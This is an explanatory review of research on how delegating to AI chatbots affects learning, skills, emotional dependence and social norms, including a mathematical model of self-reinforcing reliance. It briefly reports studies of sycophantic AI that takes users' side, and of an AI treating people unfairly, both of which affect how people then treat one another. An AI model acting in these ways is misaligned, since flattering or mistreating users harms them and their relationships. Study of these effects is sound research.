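Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special tutoring instructions, and about 70 percent of that group did. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the students allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 percent.

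A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The essays they wrote without AI in the second session also received somewhat higher marks, but that difference was similarly uncertain.

Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the estimated effect by nearly half. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session.

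Most students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. Only 9 percent used it solely to do the work for them. Those students' essays earned much higher marks than the control group's, but the whole advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without help. Because they were a handful of students who had chosen to work that way, the result adds only a little to the case against delegation.

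One likely reason these students gained when the programmers lost is that the students did not stop early. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the assignment, but those with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less writing. But outside a laboratory, many students use chatbots to finish sooner, as the dental manager does.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines what happened when students could choose whether to use AI. It uses records from an online mathematics platform from before and after ChatGPT's release to compare problems that AI could easily answer with problems that it could not. After the release, students spent less time on the problems AI could easily answer. They later did worse on those problems in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones. The most natural explanation is that they used AI in the unsupervised tests, since a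 general decline in ability or easier questions would have moved both results in the same direction.

AI improves learning on average across many experiments. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found that test scores rose by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. Many experiments in this field test purpose-built tutors rather than the chatbots people normally use, so the average doesn't measure how everyday delegation affects learning.

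In a trial with 117 participants that Fan reviews, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere.

People can also misjudge these effects. Middlebury students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who were allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was nearly right.

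### Skills that people already have

In nearly all of these experiments, people failed to develop a skill. The dental manager's case is different because she could write a good reply to a patient before she used a chatbot.

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). Before the doctors began using AI to help them spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, they found them in 28.4 percent of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they performed without AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

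Studies of other workplaces, however, suggest that using AI can improve people's skills. In a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which Yao also describes, workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had let it do the work.

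Yao's own study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Each user has a rating that rises and falls with contest results. Yao could not see who used AI and instead looked for signs of it in how people practised: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

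Yao then compared people who had reached the finals of major in-person contests that allow no AI with people who had not. Among the non-finalists, those with a markedly stronger AI-like pattern (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among the finalists, the pattern had no clear link to rating gains. Among finalists who had entered competitive programming since mid-2021, when AI coding assistants first appeared, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern tended to be on teams that scored higher in the university finals.

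Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI let through mainly the second kind. In support of this, among people who had entered competitive programming by 2018, before such tools existed, the pattern had no clear link with rating gains in either group.

Other details count against it. The change in practice did not begin abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and it was largest on harder problems, which AI handled worst, so something other than AI may have caused it. Finalists also dropped out of the sample more often than non-finalists. When Yao relaxed the rules for including people, finalists with a stronger pattern also gained less. The result for the university finals is based on only 67 people. Yao calls the comparison of ratings suggestive, and even at face value, a 6 percent smaller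 gain over years of practice is a modest difference.

### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. The school mathematics exam came minutes after the practice session, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz came right after the coding tasks. A drop measured so soon could be a lasting loss or the brief awkwardness of switching to a different way of working.

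A few studies tested people after a longer delay. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 people right after a programming session and again 48 hours later, and those who had worked without AI did better on the quiz both times. Right after the session, 85 percent of them could accurately recall a line from their own program, compared with 48 percent of the AI group. Two days later, the figures were 65 and 45 percent. The gap narrowed because the group without AI forgot more. People can be expected to remember less of a program they did not write themselves, so this measure is weak evidence of how well they can program.

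Fan reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and that those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Among the experiments that found a loss, this one had the longest delay before testing.

Benefits can last as well. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who held a mistaken belief about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against that belief. Two months later, this group still held the belief less strongly than people who had talked with an AI about something neutral.

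None of these experiments measured recovery. To do that, researchers would have to let people delegate for a while, have them work unaided again, and test them repeatedly against people who had never delegated. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use over months or years might be hard to reverse, a possibility their short experiments can't test. The dental manager's habit would be easy to undo if she could regain her skill by writing her own replies for a week, but if it took her a year, she might keep delegating even after she came to regret it.

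## Can reliance on AI reinforce itself?

Several mathematical models show how reliance on AI could, in theory, reinforce itself, and experiments give some support for the individual steps. Researchers still lack long-term data on whether the full cycle occurs in real people.

Suppose the dental manager writes decent emails, but the chatbot writes slightly better ones, so she has it write more of them. With less practice, her own writing gets worse. When she next compares one of her drafts with the chatbot's, the gap is wider, even though the chatbot hasn't improved, so she has it write even more.

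The loop can also reduce reliance. If her drafts are better than the chatbot's, she writes more of them, improves with practice and has less reason to ask for help. Two people who start out almost alike could therefore end up relying on chatbots to very different degrees, which is why the loop matters to the conjecture. Reliance reinforces itself only if delegating weakens skill and weaker skill makes people delegate more. The experiments in the previous section give mixed evidence for the first condition.

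### Skill and delegation as two equations

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop with a pair of equations. The equations describe a person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Her skill, θ, is how well she does a certain kind of task unaided, with 1 as the best possible performance. Her delegated share, p, is the fraction of those tasks she gives to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ. The paper measures error as the squared distance from perfect skill, so someone with a skill of 0.4 has an average error of 0.6², or 0.36.

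The first equation gives the rate at which her skill changes:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

Inside the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice. It is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. Δpθ is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and the skill she has to lose, and Δ sets its strength. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1, which keeps skill between them. Huang and Vishnoi present it as a modelling choice, not a finding about how people learn.

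The second equation gives the rate at which her delegation changes:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The term in square brackets is her own error minus the AI's, so she delegates more when her errors are larger than the AI's and less when they are smaller. κ sets how quickly she adjusts, and p(1 − p) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

### One ending or two

Suppose she always delegates the same share p, whatever the results. Practice and forgetting then balance at a skill of (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With p = 0.3 and Δ = 2, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. She ends up there whether she began as a novice or an expert. If she later cut her share to 0.1, she would regain some of the skill she had lost, reaching about 0.82.

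When she adjusts how much she delegates based on the results, there are two stable outcomes. Either she does everything herself and her skill rises to 1, or she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0, which stands for whatever level a person sinks to without practice. The outcome depends on where she starts, because each level of skill has a threshold for delegation above which a person slides towards low skill. This threshold rises with skill, so beginners can delegate less than experts before the slide begins.

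At one point on the line, all the forces cancel out. Her skill equals the AI's, so she has no reason to change her share, and practice exactly offsets forgetting. Mathematicians call this a saddle point. Someone exactly there would stay, but a small push off the line would send her to one ending or the other. The delegated share at the saddle is:

p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ)

With Δ = 2, the share is 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.8.

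These two figures apply to people with different skill levels, so they don't show how far a better AI lowers the limit for any one person. The saddle is always at the AI's own skill level, so 0.33 is the limit for someone with a skill of 0.5, and 0.11 is the limit for someone with a skill of 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, at every skill level, a better AI either lowers the limit, which is the share of delegated tasks at which a person tips into low skill, or leaves it unchanged. Because the limit rises with a person's skill, someone with a skill of 0.5 tips at 0.11 or less when the AI's skill is 0.8. If she delegates a fifth of her tasks, she keeps her skill with the weaker AI but loses it with the stronger one.

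The same theorem also partly counts against the conjecture. Anyone who delegates even a little will end up with low skill if AI is good enough, even if it is still imperfect. As AI approaches perfection, nearly everyone ends up delegating everything, regardless of how they started. Early habits matter most when AI is good but not overwhelming. When AI is nearly perfect, the model's prediction matches the rival explanation, that capability alone drives delegation.

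### One learner, with and without AI

Huang and Vishnoi's standard example is a learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 percent of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3. The table gives numerical solutions of the equations for her and for an identical learner without AI. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Time | Skill, with AI | Share delegated | Error, with AI | Skill, no AI | Error, no AI |
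|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The AI helps at first, but by about time 0.26 the learner without it has caught up through practice. The AI user's skill peaks at about 0.43 shortly before time 2, then falls. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this reversal always happens to learners who start out less skilled than the AI, although those on the safe side of the line later catch up.

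She would hardly notice the loss from her own results, because her error never rises back to its starting level and eventually settles at 0.25, the same as the AI's. To notice it, she would have to know how well she would have done by practising.

If she had begun by delegating 20 percent of her tasks instead of 30, she would have ended up with full skill. Huang and Vishnoi's approximate formula puts the dividing line between these two outcomes at about 24 percent for a skill of 0.4.

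### What the model takes for granted

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted their model to real people. They intend it to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and their one worked calibration uses invented data. The model's two endings are also extreme, so nobody in it can permanently delegate routine emails while keeping the skill to write difficult ones.

Variants of the model let the AI be better at some tasks than others, gave the learner two skills instead of one, added noise to her judgments, or made the AI's output depend partly on her own ability. In another variant, the AI improved over time, and people who would have kept their skill with the original system could lose it as the threshold between keeping and losing skill moved. All these variants still produced the same two kinds of ending, although for several of them the support comes from simulations rather than proofs. But every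 variant assumes that people delegate more when the AI seems to do better than they do, so none of them can test that assumption.

Some evidence supports that assumption. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research in which people commonly relied more on an AI when they judged it to be more accurate. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who used an agent to coordinate work with others reported becoming more comfortable delegating as its behaviour became more predictable. One participant expected to "intervene more at first" and then let the agent act alone if it kept getting things right.

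Other evidence suggests that results only partly explain why reliance grows. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) asked people how much they would delegate in a series of video tasks. With each further task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22 percent, while trust in the AI showed no such trend. The participants may have been learning the task, growing comfortable with AI or getting tired, and the study can't distinguish these explanations.

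People may also judge the results poorly. Yao cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which people misjudged what they knew and so delegated badly. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, pay and feedback together made people better at rejecting the chatbot's errors. The dental manager gets no such feedback, since she never learns how a patient would have reacted to her own draft. Huang and Vishnoi show that people who overrate the AI more easily end up with low skill.

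The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually approaches perfection and so overtakes any imperfect AI, which is why delegation leads to worse results in the end. But the dental manager could never catch up with a far more capable system, however much she practised. Her skill would still fall as she delegated, but her results would be better than any she could have achieved alone. The lost skill would then matter only for other reasons, such as being able to check the system or manage without it.

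### Would foresight help?

The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model reacts to present results and never considers how delegation will affect her skill. Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap* that even someone who foresees the loss of skill may not avoid it. In their model, a decision-maker who knows exactly how skill will fade chooses how much a worker uses AI, weighing output now against output later.

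The outcome depends on how much the AI boosts productivity. In one example, a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit without AI, and the AI helps novices and experts equally. The decision-maker ignores the AI if its boost is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts it because the early gains outweigh the later loss, even though the worker ends up less productive than before. Above 1.25, the AI raises productivity in both the short and the long run.

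Giving up some skill in exchange for more output now can be reasonable for someone choosing for herself. It becomes what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap when, for instance, a manager who cares about this quarter's output makes the choice and the worker lives with the consequences for a whole career. In some versions of the trap, experienced workers reach their full potential while novices lose their skill entirely, and the gap between them never closes.

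*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also finds that a better AI can reduce long-run output even when people take the future into account. The loss depends on how quickly skills fade, so it is unlikely for basic skills that people hardly forget and more likely for advanced skills they have recently acquired. Writing a tactful email may be a basic skill, in which case the dental manager is at less risk than a programmer learning a new library.

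Aouad and colleagues' result of two separate groups also requires that the AI sometimes fails and that skilled people are better at noticing. If everyone is equally good at checking the AI's work, skill clusters around a single level. When the AI is right most of the time, a novice can't spot the failures and redoing everything isn't worth the effort, so she does none of the work herself and gets no practice. An expert recognises the failures and does the work herself in those cases, which keeps her in practice.

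In this model, people keep moving up and down between skill levels, so where they began eventually makes no difference. A population could therefore divide into skilled and dependent users without anyone being locked into either group. A survey that found such a division would not be enough to confirm Huang and Vishnoi's account. Researchers would also have to show that people's initial skill levels still predicted their current ones.

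### An AI that is always there, or one that teaches

When a chatbot goes down, the dental manager has to write her own emails, which is inconvenient but gives her practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes this effect in a model of a firm and a worker. In the model, as the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less often, but the worker also gets less practice and is less prepared for each failure.

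The worker would not need the skill for those tasks if the AI were always available and never failed, but tasks can change even when the AI keeps running. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the loss of skill can stay hidden until something unusual happens. The manager might send good replies about bills for years and discover the problem when a patient threatens to sue.

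The loop is weaker when an AI teaches people while it helps them. Huang and Vishnoi tried a version in which people learn from the AI's work as they delegate, with β as the strength of that learning. Someone who delegates everything then still keeps a skill of βθₐ/(β + Δ), where θₐ is the AI's skill. If θₐ is 0.8 and Δ is 2, that person keeps a skill of 0.4 when β is 2, and 0.6 when β is 6. The low-skill outcome is still possible, but it is much less severe. When β is 2, people with a skill below 0.2 learn faster by delegating than by practising. People who are already better than the AI get worse by learning from it.

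The strength of β in practice probably depends on what people do with the answer. The Middlebury students who asked ChatGPT to explain an unfamiliar topic were learning from its answers, while the dental manager learns little from a reply she sends without reading.

### Ways to weaken the loop

Huang and Vishnoi consider three changes that could help people keep their skill:

- **Reacting faster to the AI's shortcomings.** People cut their delegation more sharply whenever they do better than the AI. In the equations, this changes nothing for someone who is still worse than the AI, because she never gets the evidence that would make her cut back. It would be little use against a far more capable system.
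- **Putting a price on delegation.** People count the future loss of skill as a cost each time they delegate, or an institution adds some friction. A cost of 0.21 would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5. Unlike the first change, this one works on beginners too.
- **Penalising AI work.** A teacher marks down AI-written work when it is detected. This makes delegation less attractive, but it depends on the teacher being able to recognise AI work.

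These are results about equations. Huang and Vishnoi didn't try any of the changes on people.

### How to find out whether the loop is real

Models alone can't settle whether reliance on AI reinforces itself, because different assumptions lead to different results. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model how AI affects both reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge. Human ability in their model can decline smoothly, lose its stable level, or rise and fall in cycles, depending on the numbers they put in. They call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

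Huang and Vishnoi describe a test in which researchers would give people many similar tasks over a long period and record which tasks each person delegated and how well they did. The researchers would also need to choose some tasks at random for everyone to do without AI. Otherwise, people might keep only the easy tasks for themselves and look more skilled than they were. With these data, the researchers could estimate where the dividing line lies and which side each person starts on.

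Huang and Vishnoi predict that people who start above the line will delegate more and lose skill, while people who start below it will delegate less and gain skill. Near the line, a small early difference, such as getting access to the AI a few weeks later, should change where some people end up. A better AI should lower the line. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their account would be in doubt if a person's side of the line didn't predict later skill, if early reliance had no effect among people who began with equal skill, or if a better AI didn't lower the line.

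### When the alternative is another person

People also turn to chatbots for comfort, where the AI competes with friends and family rather than with the user's own skill. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this use is also path-dependent and often begins by accident. Someone asks for help with an apology, as the dental manager did after the quarrel with her sister, and mentions feeling guilty. The chatbot responds warmly, which pleasantly surprises them, and next time they go to it first.

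The loop they describe starts when the user comes to think more highly of the AI, although her friends are no worse at listening than before. Going back to them seems to take more effort, because they are sometimes busy or asleep while the chatbot always answers. Shi and colleagues add that people who confide less in others may invest less in their relationships and get less practice at maintaining them. That last step resembles the loss of skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model, except that a neglected friend or relative can respond, either by calling to ask what is wrong or by no longer calling.

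The main evidence is an experiment that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned personal topics to some, non-personal topics to others, and let the rest choose. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who chose their own topics, the fall was 5.4 percent and the rise was 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

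The experiment supports the first half of the loop, in which talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again. The shifts in preference don't establish the second half, in which people who come to prefer the AI then use it more. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences are self-reported and may not match what people do. The final measurement came at the end of the 28 days, too early to show whether the change lasted.

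The results for non-personal topics also limit the claim that people become dependent unintentionally through ordinary tasks. A month of such conversations had little effect by itself. The change appeared when people talked about personal matters or were free to, so the risk from ordinary tasks depends largely on how often a request for help with an email turns into a conversation about feelings. Shi and colleagues report that about 3 percent of interactions on general-purpose services such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, while around a quarter of users in a representative American survey said they had sought it from AI.

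One proposal is that chatbots tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and regularly encourage them to raise the same worry with a friend, a relative or a professional. It would also limit how much a chatbot remembers from earlier emotional conversations, because that memory is expected to deepen attachment.

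## How do private habits become social norms?

A private habit becomes a norm when people start to expect it of each other and penalize those who don't follow it. Norms about AI are forming in offices, universities and schools, but they vary by task and group, and several discourage delegation. In experiments, a few minutes with an AI can also affect how people treat each other immediately afterwards, though nobody has shown that the effect builds up over years.

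### From common to expected

Suppose several dental practices in a town start answering complaints with a chatbot. Their managers discuss it and, since nobody objects, conclude that it is acceptable. Patients get used to a reply within the hour, so a manager who writes her own replies and sends them the next day looks slow. Eventually a company that owns several practices writes a one-hour limit into its staff handbook. No one ever decided that chatbots write better replies than managers, but by then it is hard for anyone to take the time to think through a reply.

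Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal channels and conducted more than 40 interviews, according to Sendfull's *ep. 88. AI Is An Accelerant. What Are You Feeding It?* Their article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes employees who kept several tasks going at once because AI could handle some of them in the background. Expectations of speed rose, less through explicit demands than through what people saw around them every day. Many employees felt more pressure than before they used AI.

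The standard at this company was about speed, not delegation. But working a problem through usually takes longer than pasting in an answer, so a speed standard puts pressure on someone who does the work herself, even if her colleagues admire her for it. Interviews at one technology company can't show how common this pressure is, and it probably appears there earlier than at a dental practice.

Baronchelli points out that an established norm is hard to overturn because each person is better off complying. A committed minority can still tip a group into a new norm. In experiments where people tried to agree on a name for something, about 25 percent of the group was enough, and the threshold is lower in some models. A norm about speed may be harder to change than a name, because a slow office can lose customers to a fast one, while people in a naming game only want to match each other.

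### Seeing the speed but not the delegation

People can be wrong about what others do. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) examined knowledge workers' survey answers and chat logs. Participants assumed that other people treat AI purely as a tool, but their own chats were more sociable than this supposed norm. One participant praised the AI with "Excellent work!"

People also have reasons to hide how much they use AI. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people got less credit for creative work done with AI, but just as much blame when it turned out badly. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who used AI-suggested replies seemed less likeable to the person they were talking to. Scientific journals add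 to suspicion of AI use when they expect authors to declare ChatGPT's edits but, as Baronchelli notes, not a human proofreader's.

If employees keep their AI use quiet, their colleagues will see the fast output but not the delegation behind it. People in an office could then expect everyone to work as fast as those who use AI, while looking down on anyone who admits to using it. That norm would fit the conjecture poorly, since people would be delegating under pressure without anyone approving of it.

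### What researchers and schools accept

Doctoral students draw a line between tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey that asked 3,785 PhD students in science, technology and medicine how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups:

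| Share of students | Attitude to using AI in research |
|---|---|
| 44% | Fairly comfortable with tracking and summarising the literature, much less so with writing articles, analysing data or designing experiments |
| 34% | Uncomfortable with all five tasks |
| 16% | Comfortable with nearly everything |
| 7% | Mostly answered "don't know" |

More than half of the students used AI for their research daily or weekly, so the widespread discomfort doesn't come only from people who avoid it. The largest group accepts help with finding and digesting other people's work but is wary of handing over the parts that make a study their own. If people behave as they answered, their habits of delegating depend on the task.

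The survey measured comfort, which is not quite the same as a norm. A student may feel uneasy about AI-written analysis because it might contain errors, without thinking that others should avoid it. The respondents also chose to take part, and they answered in May and June 2025, when the models were weaker. Frequent users were less likely to be uncomfortable with everything, but either use makes people more accepting or people who accept AI use it more. Students in their first two years, who had access to AI tools from the start, did not differ detectably from those further on.

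Schools have written stricter rules. In September 2026, Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reported on new restrictions in the two largest US school districts. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Institutions in several countries had already banned ChatGPT in 2023. Baronchelli thought then that outright bans would probably give way to more nuanced rules.

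A ban on all student use forbids asking for a hint as well as asking for a finished essay, so it discourages both habits in the conjecture. It also doesn't affect how students use chatbots at home in the evening. Baronchelli warns that institutions tend to copy the first or most prestigious among them instead of finding out which rule works best. Other districts may therefore follow New York and Los Angeles before anyone knows how the bans affect children's learning or habits.

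### The roles people give AI

Norms also depend on what people take the AI to be. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 300 people, each with at least 100 conversations. GPT-4o labeled the role that the user gave ChatGPT in each exchange (one message and its reply). ChatGPT was an adviser in 47.6 percent of exchanges, an assistant in 38.1 percent and a companion in 14.2 percent. These shares are approximate, because the labels agreed with human judgments only 72 percent of the time.

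The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40 percent around May 2024 to nearly 70 percent by mid-2025. By contrast, Kevin Kelly predicted in *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, on his website The Technium, that people would relate to AIs as they do to pets, aliens, spirits, slaves or overlords, and would reserve friendship and love for other humans.

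Expectations about who may give orders and who may object differ by role. The table shows what people would expect in each role if they applied the ordinary norms for a tool, or for a human in the same position.

| Role | Who gives the orders | What the user does with an answer | When the AI may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | Uses it or throws it away | Never; a tool that won't work is broken |
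| Servant | The user | Accepts it or sends it back | When an order is illegal or plainly wrong |
| Adviser | Nobody | Questions it, then decides for herself | When the matter is beyond its competence |
| Colleague | Either, by agreement | Argues with it | When it has a good reason |
| Companion | Nobody | Takes it or leaves it, tactfully | When a request would hurt someone |
| Authority | The AI | May question it but normally complies | When it judges a request unjustified |

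Researchers have measured relational norms between people. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe earlier work in which Americans thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships they considered hierarchical, such as boss and employee. They thought it worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in a friendship. Reinecke and colleagues propose asking the same questions about AI assistants, teachers and companions. People may well apply different norms to an AI teacher than to a human one.

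Karnam and colleagues class an adviser as the user's superior. That is misleading in one respect, because an accountant may know far more about tax than her client and still have no right to give him orders. The client can ignore her. For a far more capable system, the difference between advice and authority would matter a great deal, and Earp and colleagues describe how it could fade. An AI may lack any formal right to command, perhaps because it can't bear moral responsibility. But if it is consistently better than people at something, they may get used to deferring to it, and its advice acquires an informal authority that nobody granted. (Some users already go further and treat a chatbot as their master.)

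Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used software to classify about 250,000 conversations on Claude's chat service from spring 2026. In 72 percent of them, the human led and the AI assisted. This is compatible with the large share of requests for advice in the ChatGPT histories, since someone can seek advice and stay in charge.

### Different groups, different norms

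Shao and colleagues found that within nearly every kind of task, some people kept full control and others gave up almost all of it. If one way of using AI were becoming the standard, people doing the same task should be using it in much the same way. Use also differed widely between tasks. Claude did most or all of the work in 58.7 percent of conversations about making slides, compared with 4.9 percent of those about personal medical questions.

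Chatbot habits also differ between countries. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries using an index of how ready each government is to make use of AI. In countries with readier governments, users more often asked Claude to help them understand something and less often used its output unchanged. With so few countries, these correlations are uncertain, and wealth or education could explain them. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) cites a study in which Chinese users were more social and emotionally expressive with AI than American users, who kept more to the task.

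AI companionship is common in private but still has a poor reputation. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes people in relationships with AI who can't tell which rules apply to them, such as whether they owe an AI partner fidelity. They also face a stereotype that such relationships are deviant or a substitute for real ones. So a practice can spread widely without winning approval.

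This variety is evidence against the idea that society is settling on a single template for dealing with AI, but different templates could still be firmly established among, say, programmers, teachers or users of companion apps. In Baronchelli's models, norms can also compete for a long time before one suddenly wins, so variety in 2026 is weaker evidence than variety in 2036 would be.

### Do manners towards AI spread to people?

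A chatbot answers at once, never takes offence and usually agrees, so users can be as blunt and demanding as they like. Gu and colleagues suggest that people then start treating each other the same way, and call this norm leakage. It would be another way for private habits to become social ones, since people who never used a chatbot would also be affected.

In an experiment from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half of the participants believed it was a person named Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. Those who thought they had worked with an AI gave lower ratings, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person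 from this group would rate the caption lower than someone from the other group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. A second experiment had the same result, even for ratings that Taylor would never see.

Nobody in these experiments worked alone, so it is unclear whether the AI made people harsher or working with "Alex" made them kinder. People were more demanding with the AI but not significantly less polite to it. The effect was about the same size whether or not they had much experience with AI, so there is no sign that it grows with use. Tey and colleagues took the ratings immediately and don't know how long the harshness lasts.

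In other experiments, the AI's behavior mattered. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found that people who had dealt with an uncooperative bot cooperated less with humans afterwards. Dealing with uncooperative humans also affected how people treated later partners, so part of this is a general reaction to bad treatment. But contact with bots also reduced people's concern for others and their willingness to see another point of view. Gu and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers.

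In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants used ChatGPT and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had skipped a testing step. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work wrote more negative emails than those who had encouraged it to feel proud. As with Alex, blaming the AI may have made people harsher, or praising it may have put them in a generous mood.

The evidence on longer periods is much weaker. Gu and colleagues rely on a 28-day ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier users reported socialising less. Everyone in that experiment used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with non-users, and people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to it more. Gu and colleagues accept that the experiment can't show that heavier use caused people to socialise less, and that it is unknown how long norm leakage lasts or how large it is in the real world.

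A better-designed study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,364 people for three weeks. It randomly assigned some of them to discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that took their side, and others to do so with a neutral one. Those with the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people. This is the best evidence so far that repeated conversations with AI affect what people want from each other. The finding is about satisfaction, though, and provides little evidence of whether anyone became ruder.

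### Please, thank you and commands

The security expert Bruce Schneier has twice warned that giving orders to chatbots could make people curt. In *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots*, Cahn and Schneier (2024) admitted that they typed "please" to ChatGPT and couldn't say whether the danger applied to "one user in a billion" or to a large share of users. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer (2026) cited a 2022 study in which children in homes with voice assistants became curt and expected obedience.

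Users seem to be less polite to chatbots than to people. According to Gu and colleagues, they are more direct and commanding with chatbots, and use less hedging and fewer polite phrases. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which politeness declined over the course of an interaction, and declined faster with AI than between people. But bluntness is normal with machines, and people have typed bare words into search engines for decades without talking to each other that way.

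A 2019 study by Burton and Gaskin, which Earp and colleagues cite, found that politeness to digital assistants had no influence on politeness to people. Those assistants were much less humanlike than current chatbots, so the result may be out of date. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, also see little evidence that people who insult AI assistants go on to insult other people. Some insults are playful. In one study they cite, people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter, but the researchers attributed this to those people's antisocial tendencies.

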